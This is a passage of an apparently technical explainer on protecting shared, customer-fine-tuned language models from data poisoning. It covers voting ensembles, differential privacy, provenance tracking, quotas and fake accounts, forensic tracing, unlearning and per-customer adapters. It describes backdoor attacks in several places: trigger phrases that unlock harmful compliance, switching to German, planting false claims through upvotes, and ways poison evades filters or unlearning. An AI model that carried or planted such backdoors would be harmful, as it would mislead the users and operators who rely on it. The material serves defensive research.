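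Ghitu and Wicker's largest test used tool calls, which let a model trigger actions in other software, such as transferring money. They took 50,000 examples covering 150 tools from a dataset called Toucan, divided them into 500 shards of 100, and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to change at least 249 records, about 0.5% of the data, to force a different call. The maximum possible with 500 shards is about 250, so nearly all the models must have produced the same call.

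The ensemble called the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the test doesn't show how much splitting the data lowered accuracy.

They also tested preference training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. They split the data into 20 shards and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on such pairs. They tested three models with one to four billion weights: OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. A variant of the vote added a run-off between the leading options.

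| Certified result, range across the three models | k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, plain vote | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% |
| First token cannot change, with run-off | 100% | 42–62% |
| Average length of the stable opening, with run-off | about 8 tokens | about 1 token |
| First harmful token ruled out, each prompt separately | 100% | 26–55% |
| First harmful token ruled out, 100 prompts together | 100% | 93–99% |

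With a single change, all three models reached 100% on both measures of validity. Nine changes is close to the limit for 20 shards, because stability then requires a lead of 19 votes, which practically only a unanimous vote achieves.

Ghitu and Wicker's headline result of over 90% validity at k = 9 comes from the table's last row, which certifies all 100 prompts jointly. More prompts are safe under this joint certificate because the same nine corrupted shards apply to all of them, whereas the per-prompt certificates let the attacker pick the nine shards that matter most for each prompt. The joint certificate shows how many prompts are safe but not which ones, so the per-prompt figures of 26–55% are more relevant to a hostile customer who wants one wrong answer to one question.

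The 20-shard ensembles were also tested against a real attack, which altered about 10% of the preference data so that the models would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" In the worst cases for single models, the attack succeeded 40–49% of the time, and the ensembles reduced that to below 6%. No certificate covers an attack of this size, which probably put poison in every shard. Voting may not be the only reason for the lower success rate, because each ensemble member trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may have learned the backdoor less well.

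Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, gives better certificates than DPO. But they compared 500 shards of tool calls with 20 shards of open-ended conversation, so the difference could come from the task or the number of shards.

The main practical obstacle is the computation needed to run the models. On one graphics processor, answering a tool-call prompt took 0.3 seconds with the original model and 150 seconds with 500 models run one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the rest, made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median budget to 163 records.

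### Putting each customer in one shard

Hashing individual records works as a defense when the attacker controls only a few of them. In the running example, the hostile customer has 100 records, which would reach about 43 of the 50 models if spread at random over the 50 shards. A customer who knew the hash function could word the records to reach all 50. In either case most of the models would be affected, so no vote among them could certify an answer.

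The operator can instead hash the customer's account number, so that all of one customer's records go to the same shard. The customer then controls one vote, whether they supply 100 records or 10,000, and k counts customers rather than records. The proof is otherwise unchanged. A vote of 38, 9 and 3 would now hold against 14 hostile customers, who might supply 1,400 records between them.

A lead of three votes is enough to protect an answer from one hostile customer. With five models, each trained on the records of a different 200 customers, an answer is protected whenever at least four models agree. Answering takes about five times the usual compute. A customer with accounts in two of the training sets could still overturn a four-to-one vote. The operator also needs to know which customer supplied each record, so it may not be possible to split de-identified data this way.

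*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in federated learning, where many parties train a model together without handing over their data. It assigned parties to groups by hashing their user IDs, which they cannot change after registering. With 1,000 parties in 500 groups, it certified correct labels for 81% of MNIST test digits against 100 hostile parties. When the parties' data differed more, as customers' data probably would, the best figure was 74%. Ordinary joint training was more accurate without an attacker, but a single hostile party reduced its certified accuracy to zero. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) used random groups that could overlap, and certified correct labels for 88% of digits against 20 hostile parties out of 1,000.

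The *FLCert* experiments also included next-word prediction on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with each user as one party. This task is closer to the shared assistant, although the network was small and of an older type. With more groups, the vote could generally withstand more hostile parties, but accuracy was lower when nobody was attacking.

When the data is grouped by customer, the vote can leave out knowledge that appears in only one customer's data, and this may not show up in overall accuracy. For example, if only one customer has written about a rare printer fault, only one model learns the fix, and the others outvote it.

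*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) also trains one model per source but avoids running them all for every user. The models jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and the operator trains a fresh model on those answers and deploys only that one. One of the paper's rules for combining the models gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A token that only one source promotes therefore gains little probability.

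In one test, two sources both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it to begin with a different odd word. The final model kept the jokes and largely dropped the odd words. The method relies on more sources teaching the useful behaviour than teaching any one harmful behaviour, and the evidence for it is experimental. In principle, a certificate could carry over to the final model if the operator trusted the prompts and could certify every new answer, because the poison would then not change the final model's training data. In this method, however, the prompts come from the sources, so a hostile source still affects that data.

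### Bounding the weights directly

Other certificates apply to a single model and ordinary training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight throughout training. At each step, it calculates how far the allowed changes to the data could push each weight and widens the limits to match. The final limits enclose every model that the attacker could have produced. If all of those models give the same answer to a prompt, that answer is certified.

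Computing the limits in the simplest way usually adds less time than two ordinary training runs take, and the operator still serves only one model. But the limits are often too wide to be useful, because the method assumes the worst changes for each weight separately, even though no single set of poisoned records could be the worst for all of them at once. Useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes over the data. The limits were also especially loose for multi-class cross-entropy, the measure of error that language models normally train on.

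*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids loose bounds by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem and solving for the worst possible attack. It reports exact answers only for small linear models, and each answer holds for one random seed and one order of the data.

These methods could eventually strengthen voting. The 2k+1 rule assumes that one changed record can control a shard's vote. If an operator could prove that each shard's answer stays the same after any single change to its data, an attacker would need at least two changes per vote, and the certified budget would roughly double.

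For preference data, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a simpler measure than splitting and voting, removing the K pairs where a reversed preference would most affect training or giving them less weight. Removal helps most when the attacker has concentrated on those pairs, but it also discards any unaltered pairs among them.

### Voting compared with differential privacy

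A voting certificate guarantees the winner only up to a fixed number of changes. If the votes are split 38, 9 and 3, the winner stays the same after any 14 changes, but the proof does not cover 15. Under differential privacy, protection weakens gradually as the number of poisoned records grows. If clean training would produce a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million, 14 poisoned records raise the upper limit on that probability to about four in a million at ε = 0.1, ignoring δ. At ε = 1, the limit exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing.

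The privacy bound is available before any prompt arrives, and it covers any prompt chosen without knowledge of the noise. A voting certificate covers a single prompt, and the operator must count the votes to learn its size. Many prompts get a small certificate or none. But the count works for any prompt, including one with a trigger that the attacker found by searching the finished models. Cao and colleagues found similar certified accuracy for images with and without a backdoor trigger. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't check such prompts in advance, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

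Private training protects the model's weights, so the guarantee still holds if the operator compresses or copies the model. A voting certificate applies to the ensemble's answer, so it no longer holds if the operator replaces the ensemble with one model. Voting works better when the guarantee must cover all of a customer's records, because the operator only has to keep those records in the same part of the split, whereas private training usually needs more noise.

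Both guarantees cover only training data. All 50 models in an ensemble normally read the same context, so one poisoned passage in it could sway every vote unless the operator also separates the passages and takes a vote across them.

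## Tracking where records came from and keeping customers' contributions apart

Private training and voting both limit the effect of k poisoned units, but neither shows how many units one party controls. To count those units, the operator needs provenance, which is a record of where each item came from, who supplied it and how it was altered.

An operator who tracks which customer supplied each record can cap each customer's share, test one customer's records separately, trace a harmful answer to an account and remove that account's records. Noise and voting, by contrast, restrain honest and hostile customers equally and leave the hostile one in place. The operator can also keep customers' records entirely separate, which can reduce one customer's influence on another through the weights to zero. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, point to deterrence as another benefit,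 since an attacker has to escape every investigation.

### Signing records and logging changes

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The customer's software hashes a record and uses a private key to turn the result into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record, and the check fails if even one letter has changed since it was signed.

Official guidance relies heavily on signatures. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not change old ones. The supplier signs the original data, and anyone who later revises it signs the revision. The operator checks the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborts the run and audits the data.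 The agencies include fine-tuning and learning from human feedback among the processes that need signed data, and they want user feedback held to the same security standards as other training data. The guidance is advisory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

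These measures work well against tampering. Many image datasets are only lists of web links, and the agencies warn that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the images, in some cases for as little as $60. Checking the images against hashes taken when the list was made reveals the change. Signatures also protect data that has already passed a filter. As Shan and colleagues point out, an attacker who breaches the server after filtering but before training avoids the filter.

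Lineage is harder to track when several parties shape one record, as the end user, the customer and the company's model all do in a support product like Fin. A full lineage includes all of them, along with the model's version. An operator who wants to avoid undercounting any party's records should count the record toward every party that could have shaped it.

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key, possibly a thief, signed this exact text. It doesn't show that the text is true or harmless, and a hostile customer can sign a false refund deadline as easily as a correct one. The agencies quote the same caveat about content credentials (signed details attached to a media file), which help establish where the file came from but cannot show that its content is "true".

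Provenance tracking can show how many records, k, a customer contributed, but bounding the influence of those k records requires a method such as private training or voting.

### Quotas and fake accounts

A quota lets the operator limit how many training records each contributor controls. Under private training at ε = 0.1 per record, ignoring δ, a hostile customer with 100 records can multiply the probability of a harmful answer by at most about 22,000. A quota of ten records lowers that limit to about 2.7. A quota also limits how many votes one contributor can spoil. If the operator hashes individual records into 50 shards, ten added records can spoil at most ten votes, and a vote of 38, 9 and 3 keeps the same winner with up to 14 spoiled.

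The drawback of a quota is that it discards data. In the running example, a quota of ten keeps 10,000 of the 100,000 records. If the batch size is unchanged, each remaining record appears in ten times as many batches over the same number of training steps, so private training needs more noise to reach the same ε.

A quota also gives a hostile customer a reason to open more accounts, a tactic called a Sybil attack. Twenty accounts with ten records each supply 200 records, twice what the customer had before the quota, and every record is within the limit and correctly signed. The privacy factor rises to e^20, or about 485 million, which rules out almost nothing. Assigning whole accounts to shards doesn't solve this either, because twenty accounts hashed at random into 50 shards would reach about 17 of the models on average, and the vote above withstands only 14.

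No proof about training can establish how many accounts one party holds. The operator can make it harder to use many accounts, for example by requiring payment, checking company registrations or waiting some months before an account's data enters training. It can also count by a unit that is harder to create in large numbers, such as a legal entity. When the operator is unsure whether accounts belong to the same party, merging them is safer. Wrongly merging two honest companies makes them share a quota and loses some training data, but the guarantee still holds, whereas counting one hostile party as two may break it. Merging helps less against an intruder who has hijacked the accounts of several unrelated customers.

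The operator can count each customer's records without keeping names on them. It can replace each customer's name with a random code, use the same code on all of that customer's records, and store the list matching codes to names elsewhere under tighter access. The code is enough for quotas, sharding, and the tests described next.

### Testing a source by leaving it out

Some poisoned data lowers a model's accuracy, and an operator can look for it one source at a time. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group the training data by origin, such as a device or a user account. They train one model with a source's data and another without it. If the model trained without it is more accurate on trusted examples, they discard the source. Testing whole sources makes the damage easier to detect than testing single records, and takes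 fewer training runs.

Many operators have no trusted examples. For them, Baracaldo and colleagues split every source's records at random into a training half and an evaluation half, and test a source by removing its records from both. Removing them from the training half alone can make a hostile source look useful. In a small simulation, poison moved a classifier's dividing line from the correct position of 0 to 2.84. Training without the poison moved the line to −0.20, but accuracy fell from 82% to 78% on an evaluation half that still contained the poison, so the test would have kept the hostile source. Accuracy rose to 93% when the source was removed from the evaluation half as well. The operator needs provenance to know which evaluation records to remove.

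The main experiments used simulated sensors and support vector machines, a type of small classifier. In one set-up, two of twelve devices were hostile and supplied 200 of the 1,000 training points, which lowered accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The method needed at least 120 trusted points before it helped, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect detection. When half or more of the devices were hostile, it brought no gain in one series of tests and a partial gain in another. With 50 points per device and a tenth of the devices hostile, the defence reduced average accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, presumably because it threw out honest devices.

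A shared language model is a much harder case. The attacker in this work wants to lower overall accuracy, so the damage shows up in an accuracy test. That test can miss a backdoor, which leaves ordinary answers unchanged, and a hostile customer whose other records are useful may even improve the score. Testing 1,000 customers also takes about 1,000 extra rounds of fine-tuning per update. The method assumes that sources act independently, and Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion to future work. If 20 accounts teach the same false answer, removing one leaves 19 to teach it, and the test may show no difference.

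### From a bad answer back to its source

An operator can also wait until the model gives a harmful answer, then try to trace it to the training records that contributed to it. The best-known tool for this is the influence function, which estimates how an output would change if one record had slightly less weight in training. It uses derivatives of the model's error, so the operator doesn't have to retrain the model for each record.

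Influence functions did poorly when Shan and colleagues tried them on a backdoored image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Less than 69% of the records the method flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found less than 69% of the poisoned records (recall). On the much larger ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Shan and colleagues say the accuracy was poor because a backdoor needs a group of records, and each one has so little effect that it is hard to measure. *Poison Forensics* therefore searches for groups. *Delta-Influence* (2024) later used influence functions to identify and unlearn poison.

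The search starts from one bad input and the wrong output it produced:

1. For each training record, the program estimates how unlearning that record would shift the weights in the model's last layer.
2. It sorts the records into two clusters with similar effects.
3. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster and gives it the bad input again. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong output as before, the attack did not need that cluster, and the program sets the cluster aside as innocent.
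4. It repeats the process on the remaining records until it can set no more aside.

Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. A search took about 11 minutes for a backdoor on CIFAR-10 and three and a half hours on a dataset of 2.6 million faces. Shan and colleagues also tried four ways an attacker might evade the search, and the most effective lowered precision and recall by less than four percentage points.

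High precision in these tests doesn't guarantee high precision for the shared assistant, where poison is much rarer. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. With the reported 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall, the search found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean images. If the same error rates held for the assistant, with 100 poisoned records among 100,000, the search would flag about 99 poisoned records and 55 clean ones, so more than a third of the flagged records would be clean.

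Tracking which account each record came from largely fixes this problem. The 99 flagged poisoned records all lead to one account, while the 55 flagged innocent ones should be scattered over many. Together, the flags are strong evidence against that customer, even though each is only weak evidence against a single record. An attacker could undo this advantage by spreading the 100 poisoned records over 100 fake accounts, because most of those accounts would have one flagged record each and look much like the innocent ones.

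The evidence comes from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model can word the same false claim in many ways, so it is harder to measure whether forgetting a cluster has removed the claim. The search also finds only the poison behind the reported answer, so a second backdoor in the same model would remain. Someone must first notice and report the bad answer, and a user who has called a fraudster's phone number given by the model may not do so for some time.

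In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace an attack on federated learning to the parties responsible. Their experiments also confirm that existing defences applied during training often achieve little when many parties are malicious or when the parties' data differ widely, as customers' data probably do.

### Removing a source

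Once the operator has identified a hostile customer, the surest remedy is to return to the model from before fine-tuning and train again without that customer's records. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that retraining from scratch fully removes a user's influence but takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning again on 100,000 records takes far less than training a language model from nothing. It takes more if the operator builds each new version on the previous one, because the operator must then return to the last version that predates the customer's first record and redo every update since. If the operator has kept each customer's records in a single shard, only that shard's model needs retraining.

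*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) stresses that any unidentified poison left in the data can plant the backdoor again when the model is retrained. Products that train on their own answers are especially exposed. While the poisoned model was in service, it may have given the false answer to other customers, and the company may have saved those conversations as training records under those customers' names. Deleting the hostile customer's account would leave these copies in place. Lineage that records which model version produced each answer at least shows which records to check.

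Unlearning methods try to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. Poison made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the data. Each method received the complete list of poisoned records, which a real operator would rarely have, and a generous computation limit of 10% of what the original training used. No method removed every type of poison.

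The simplest method is to continue training on the clean records. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered a classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Ten more passes over the clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But accuracy alone can mislead an operator about whether a model is repaired, because the same method typically failed against targeted poison, which changes the answer only for chosen inputs. On GPT-2, the targeted attack used film reviews with a trigger word such as "Disney", and no method fully removed its effect. Some methods that reduced the traces of another kind of poison in GPT-2 still failed on this one.

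The usual check on unlearning, which uses the model's error on a record to infer whether that record was in the training set, was also too weak. Most of the eight methods did well on it. But Pawelczyk and colleagues had added random noise to some training inputs and kept a copy, and they could still detect that noise in the supposedly cleaned models.

They offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear and logistic models. First, poisoned records move the weights further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. Second, the change is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which clean data moves the weights, so more training on clean data does little to reverse it.

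Later results have not overturned this finding. *MUBox* (2025) again assumed that the operator had identified all the poison, and tested unlearning on image classifiers. Success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One technique balanced accuracy and removal well when the attacker had flipped labels, but another failed to maintain accuracy when the number of poisoned records rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Schoepf and Foster made progress on side effects in the harder case, where the operator has found only part of the poison, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with an earlier method to 1.41%. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), whose latest version covers work up to May 2026, still lists verifiable forgetting, provenance and traceability as directions for future research.

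An attacker can even exploit the removal of records. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who supplies poisoned records along with others that hide their effect, then asks the operator to delete the second group. The model trained on the remaining records shows the harmful behaviour, even if the operator carries out the request perfectly. If one account supplied both groups, an operator with provenance records can protect itself by deleting everything from that account, but the attacker can use two accounts. Marchant and colleagues describe an attack that makes unlearning require more computation. Some unlearning methods come with a proof that the error stays below a limit, and retrain the model fully when they would exceed it. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains how records crafted to produce large errors trigger this retraining more often, so unlearning saves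 the operator much less computation.

### A separate adapter for each customer

All these difficulties arise because records from many customers shape the same weights. An operator can avoid them by keeping the base model fixed and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each customer.

LoRA is the most familiar type. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). When the customer sends a prompt, the model uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. A thousand adapters of that size take about four times the storage of the matrices they modify, far less than a thousand full copies.

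If customer 1's prompts use only the base model and customer 1's adapter, and no other customer's data went into either, then other customers' training records cannot change the answers through the weights. This guarantee holds no matter how many records a hostile customer supplies or how many accounts it opens, and it requires no ε accounting or vote counting.

Separate adapters keep customers' contributions apart only under strict conditions. The operator must not have trained the base model on customers' data, and the software must load the right adapter every time. Customers must not share a reward model trained on everyone's ratings, and the operator must not later merge the adapters into one model to save money. Li and colleagues describe attackers who publish backdoored adapters for others to download and merge, and they list making the backdoor survive a merge among attackers' usual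 aims. Separate adapters also don't stop an employee or end user from poisoning one customer's data and misleading everyone that customer serves.

Customers lose the benefit of pooling their data. In the running example, each adapter learns from 100 records instead of 100,000. A fix that only one customer has worked out never reaches the other 999. A customer with plenty of data may hardly notice, but a small or new one could end up with little more than the base model.

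A compromise is to train a common model on everyone's records with differential privacy, then give each customer an adapter trained without noise on only that customer's records. A hostile customer can then affect another customer's weights only through the common model, because the other customer's adapter isn't trained on the hostile customer's records. The original bound therefore still holds by the post-processing rule. This argument fails if the hostile customer has influenced the other customer's records, which may have happened if they contain answers from an earlier shared model. The bound on the common model also still requires a reliable count of each party's records.

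### Modules that can be switched off

Modular models keep contributions apart but let people use them together. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to one or more sub-networks called experts. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, lets data owners train their own experts separately, each alongside a frozen public model. Whoever runs the combined model can include or leave out an expert without further training.

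Switching off a module removes its owner's data exactly, provided that neither the router nor any other module learned from that data or from the module's answers. Unlearning has so far failed to do this. The operator can also switch modules off to trace a harmful output to its source without retraining. If the model gives out a fraudster's telephone number, the operator can repeat the prompt with each module off in turn and see when the number disappears. If two modules learned the same number, it could still appear with either one off, so the operator might have to switch modules off in groups.

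While a hostile module is on, nothing in the design limits how it can change the answers to prompts that reach it. Its owner may affect fewer answers than in a pooled model if the router sends it only a narrow range of questions, but this isn't guaranteed. Experts are much larger than adapters and need far more data, so they suit a handful of organisations with big collections better than a thousand customers with 100 records each.

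Customers with separate weights still share the base model, including any poisoning its developers missed. They often share the document store and memory too, so the operator also has to track who wrote each stored passage and memory entry, and decide which customers' queries may use it.

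## How many records one party controls and how many the guarantees tolerate

The hostile customer in the running example supplies 100 of the 100,000 fine-tuning records, or 0.1%. Earlier studies of poisoning often reported only the attacker's share of the data, but recent experiments suggest that the number of poisoned records matters far more, and that a large training set therefore protects very little. A single customer can supply as many poisoned records as the attacks in these experiments needed.

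### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights and were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, with more text for the larger models. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

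Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens at each step of a text and is very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text, and with 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. It worked about equally well on the 13-billion-weight model, where 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and on the 600-million-weight model, where they made up 0.0035%.

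Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned records the model had seen. Packing many poisoned records into the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.

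### Poisoned records in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the stage at which customers' records normally enter. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. For each poisoned record, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, and they filled the rest with harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 records to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned records the attack needed.

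One of these models had trained on 1,000 records, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. When the phrase was similar to the trigger but wrong, it refused 93% of the time.

Souly and colleagues repeated the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, with sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned records. That is less than 0.1% of the largest set, and less than the hostile customer in the running example supplies. Teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests took more poisoned records than it had on Llama. The team could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

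Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to the results. Taken at face value, these imply that with a training set a hundred times larger, an attacker needs about five more poisoned records for the same success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo and three or four more on Llama. The formulas are less reliable for absolute numbers. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 records, fewer than it took in the experiments, perhaps because of rounding. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

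The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned records an attack needed much more than the amount of clean data did. Lowering it sixteenfold on GPT-3.5-turbo raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An operator can make attacks harder this way, but the model will presumably also learn more slowly from honest records.

### What these experiments leave open

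When all the poisoned records came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on clean records gradually removed the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean records. This is less reassuring for a product that retrains on new customer data every month, since a hostile customer can supply new poisoned records each time.

Souly and colleagues also tried to remove the German backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. On GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such records brought the success rate below 30%, and on Pythia similar training brought it almost to zero. The test favours the defender, who knew which behaviour to correct. Ordinary safety training may also weaken or remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it already teaches the model to refuse. But a company that doesn't know its assistant gives out a fraudster's telephone number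 would have no records that correct that behaviour.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the full training that companies give a model before release. The earlier results they review are mixed. In one study, gibberish backdoors survived later training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. The new experiments also covered only simple behaviours, so it is unclear whether making an agent take a particular harmful action in a particular situation would need many more records.

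Attacks of this size can work, but the counts don't rule out success with fewer records, and 20 were enough at the highest learning rate. An operator who treats "250 documents" as a safety threshold would be misusing the result.

### Poisoning through votes

In the fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wrote both the prompts and the answers. A user who can only write prompts and vote on the replies has much less control, and Hillel and colleagues tested what such a user can achieve. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces the false claim, then upvotes the replies that contain it. The models they tested produced the claim in about 43% to 68% of replies, so collecting 100 upvoted falsehoods would take roughly 200 conversations.

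The experiments used two open models with seven billion weights, and most of the reported results are for Zephyr-7B-beta. The training method was KTO, which learns from single votes for or against a reply.

| What the user tried to plant | Poisoned records | Share of tests with the poisoned result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about invented animals, two-option questions | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
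| False financial news, two-option questions | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% |
| False financial news, two-option questions | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code, two-option questions | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code, open-ended requests | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False claims, open-ended questions | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

Random guessing between two options would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% result for invented animals means the attack removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a preference for the falsehood. The 65% result shows a real but modest preference for the falsehood. The news result is stronger evidence about dilution, because 10,000 clean records did not erase the effect of 100 poisoned ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned records all push the weights in the same direction, while clean feedback mostly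 pushes in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them.

The attack on facts nearly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to what customers ask. With up to 2,000 poisoned records in a set of 5,000, the model went back to its original kind of answer. Insecure code was much easier to plant, probably because the model could already write both safe and unsafe versions of the program and only had to switch from one to the other. This evidence suggests that poisoned records are more dangerous when the model could plausibly have produced either output than when it has to learn something new.

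The attack was also much weaker under direct preference optimisation, the method Ghitu and Wicker used, which trains on pairs of answers. The reported effect was 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though the wording doesn't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to those for KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51–65%. In all cases the models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an operator who monitored only such scores would not notice the attack.

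### The same 100 records under different guarantees

Suppose the hostile customer contributes all 100 records and the operator has chosen one of the guarantees in the table. For the privacy rows, those records can multiply the probability of a harmful answer by at most the listed factor, ignoring δ.

| Guarantee | What it allows the customer |
|---|---|
| Privacy for each record, ε = 1 | A factor of e^100, or about 10^43 |
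| Privacy for each record, ε = 0.01 | A factor of 2.7 |
| Privacy for each customer, ε = 1 | A factor of 2.7 |
| Privacy for each customer, ε = 8 | A factor of about 2,980 |
| Vote of 50 models, records split individually | No certificate, since the maximum is 24 changed records |
| Vote of 500 models, records split individually | No change to the answer if the lead is at least 201 votes |
| Vote of 5 models, customers kept whole | No change to the answer if at least four models agree |

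If ε = 1 applies to each record, the guarantee lets a party with 100 records raise the probability of a harm by a factor of up to e^100, which is too large to rule out any harm. Operators who advertise a model as trained with "ε = 1" may therefore be promising their other customers nothing about such a party. They also need to state the privacy unit, that is, whether ε covers one record or all of a party's records.

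If a model trained on clean data would give out a fraudster's number with a probability of one in ten billion, a factor of 2,980 raises that to only about three in ten million, which is still excellent protection. But if the clean model already has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stating a wrong refund rule, the same factor gives a limit above 1, which offers no protection.

δ needs more care when the unit is a customer. For one hostile customer, δ is added to the limit on the chance of harm. Abadi and colleagues' rule of keeping δ below one divided by the number of units would permit values close to 0.001 with only 1,000 customers. A δ of that size allows almost a 0.1% chance of harm by itself, however unlikely the harm was under clean training.

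Attacks have been found to need a roughly constant number of records, so voting can protect against them better as the dataset grows. More data allows more shards, which raises the largest possible certificate. At 100 records per shard, 5,000 records make 50 shards and tolerate at most 24 changed records, while 100,000 make 1,000 shards and tolerate up to 499. An attack that needs 90 records would exceed the first limit, but a near-unanimous vote across 1,000 shards would withstand it. The larger vote requires the operator to run 1,000 models.

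### Making the customer the privacy unit

Ordinary DP-SGD hides the influence of one record but not the combined influence of a hundred. In the earlier example, training takes 10,000 steps, each record is used in about 100 of them, a record can shift a step's sum by at most C, and the noise is about 4C per step. Over the whole run, one record can shift the total by about 100C in a chosen direction. The noise partly cancels from step to step and adds up to only about 400C, which still hides that shift. If 100 records all shift the total in the same direction, they move it by about 10,000C, or 25 times the noise.

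*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to protect a user's entire contribution. In the first, called group privacy after the rule it relies on, the operator caps the number of records per user, runs DP-SGD as usual, and adds enough noise to keep the total privacy loss from a user's remaining records within the desired ε.

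User-wise DP-SGD changes the training step so that each batch is a random sample of customers. For each customer in the batch, the program computes gradients for several records, averages them and clips the average to length C. It then adds up the clipped averages and adds noise. A customer can shift the sum by at most C at each step, whether it supplied 100 records or 10,000. The accounting is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD with customers in place of records, so the settings above would give ε ≈ 1.26 for each customer.

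Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) independently studied the same two methods in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) points out that the algorithms are the same despite their different names. The 2024 paper's main theoretical result concerns group privacy, where the general formula requires far more noise than necessary.

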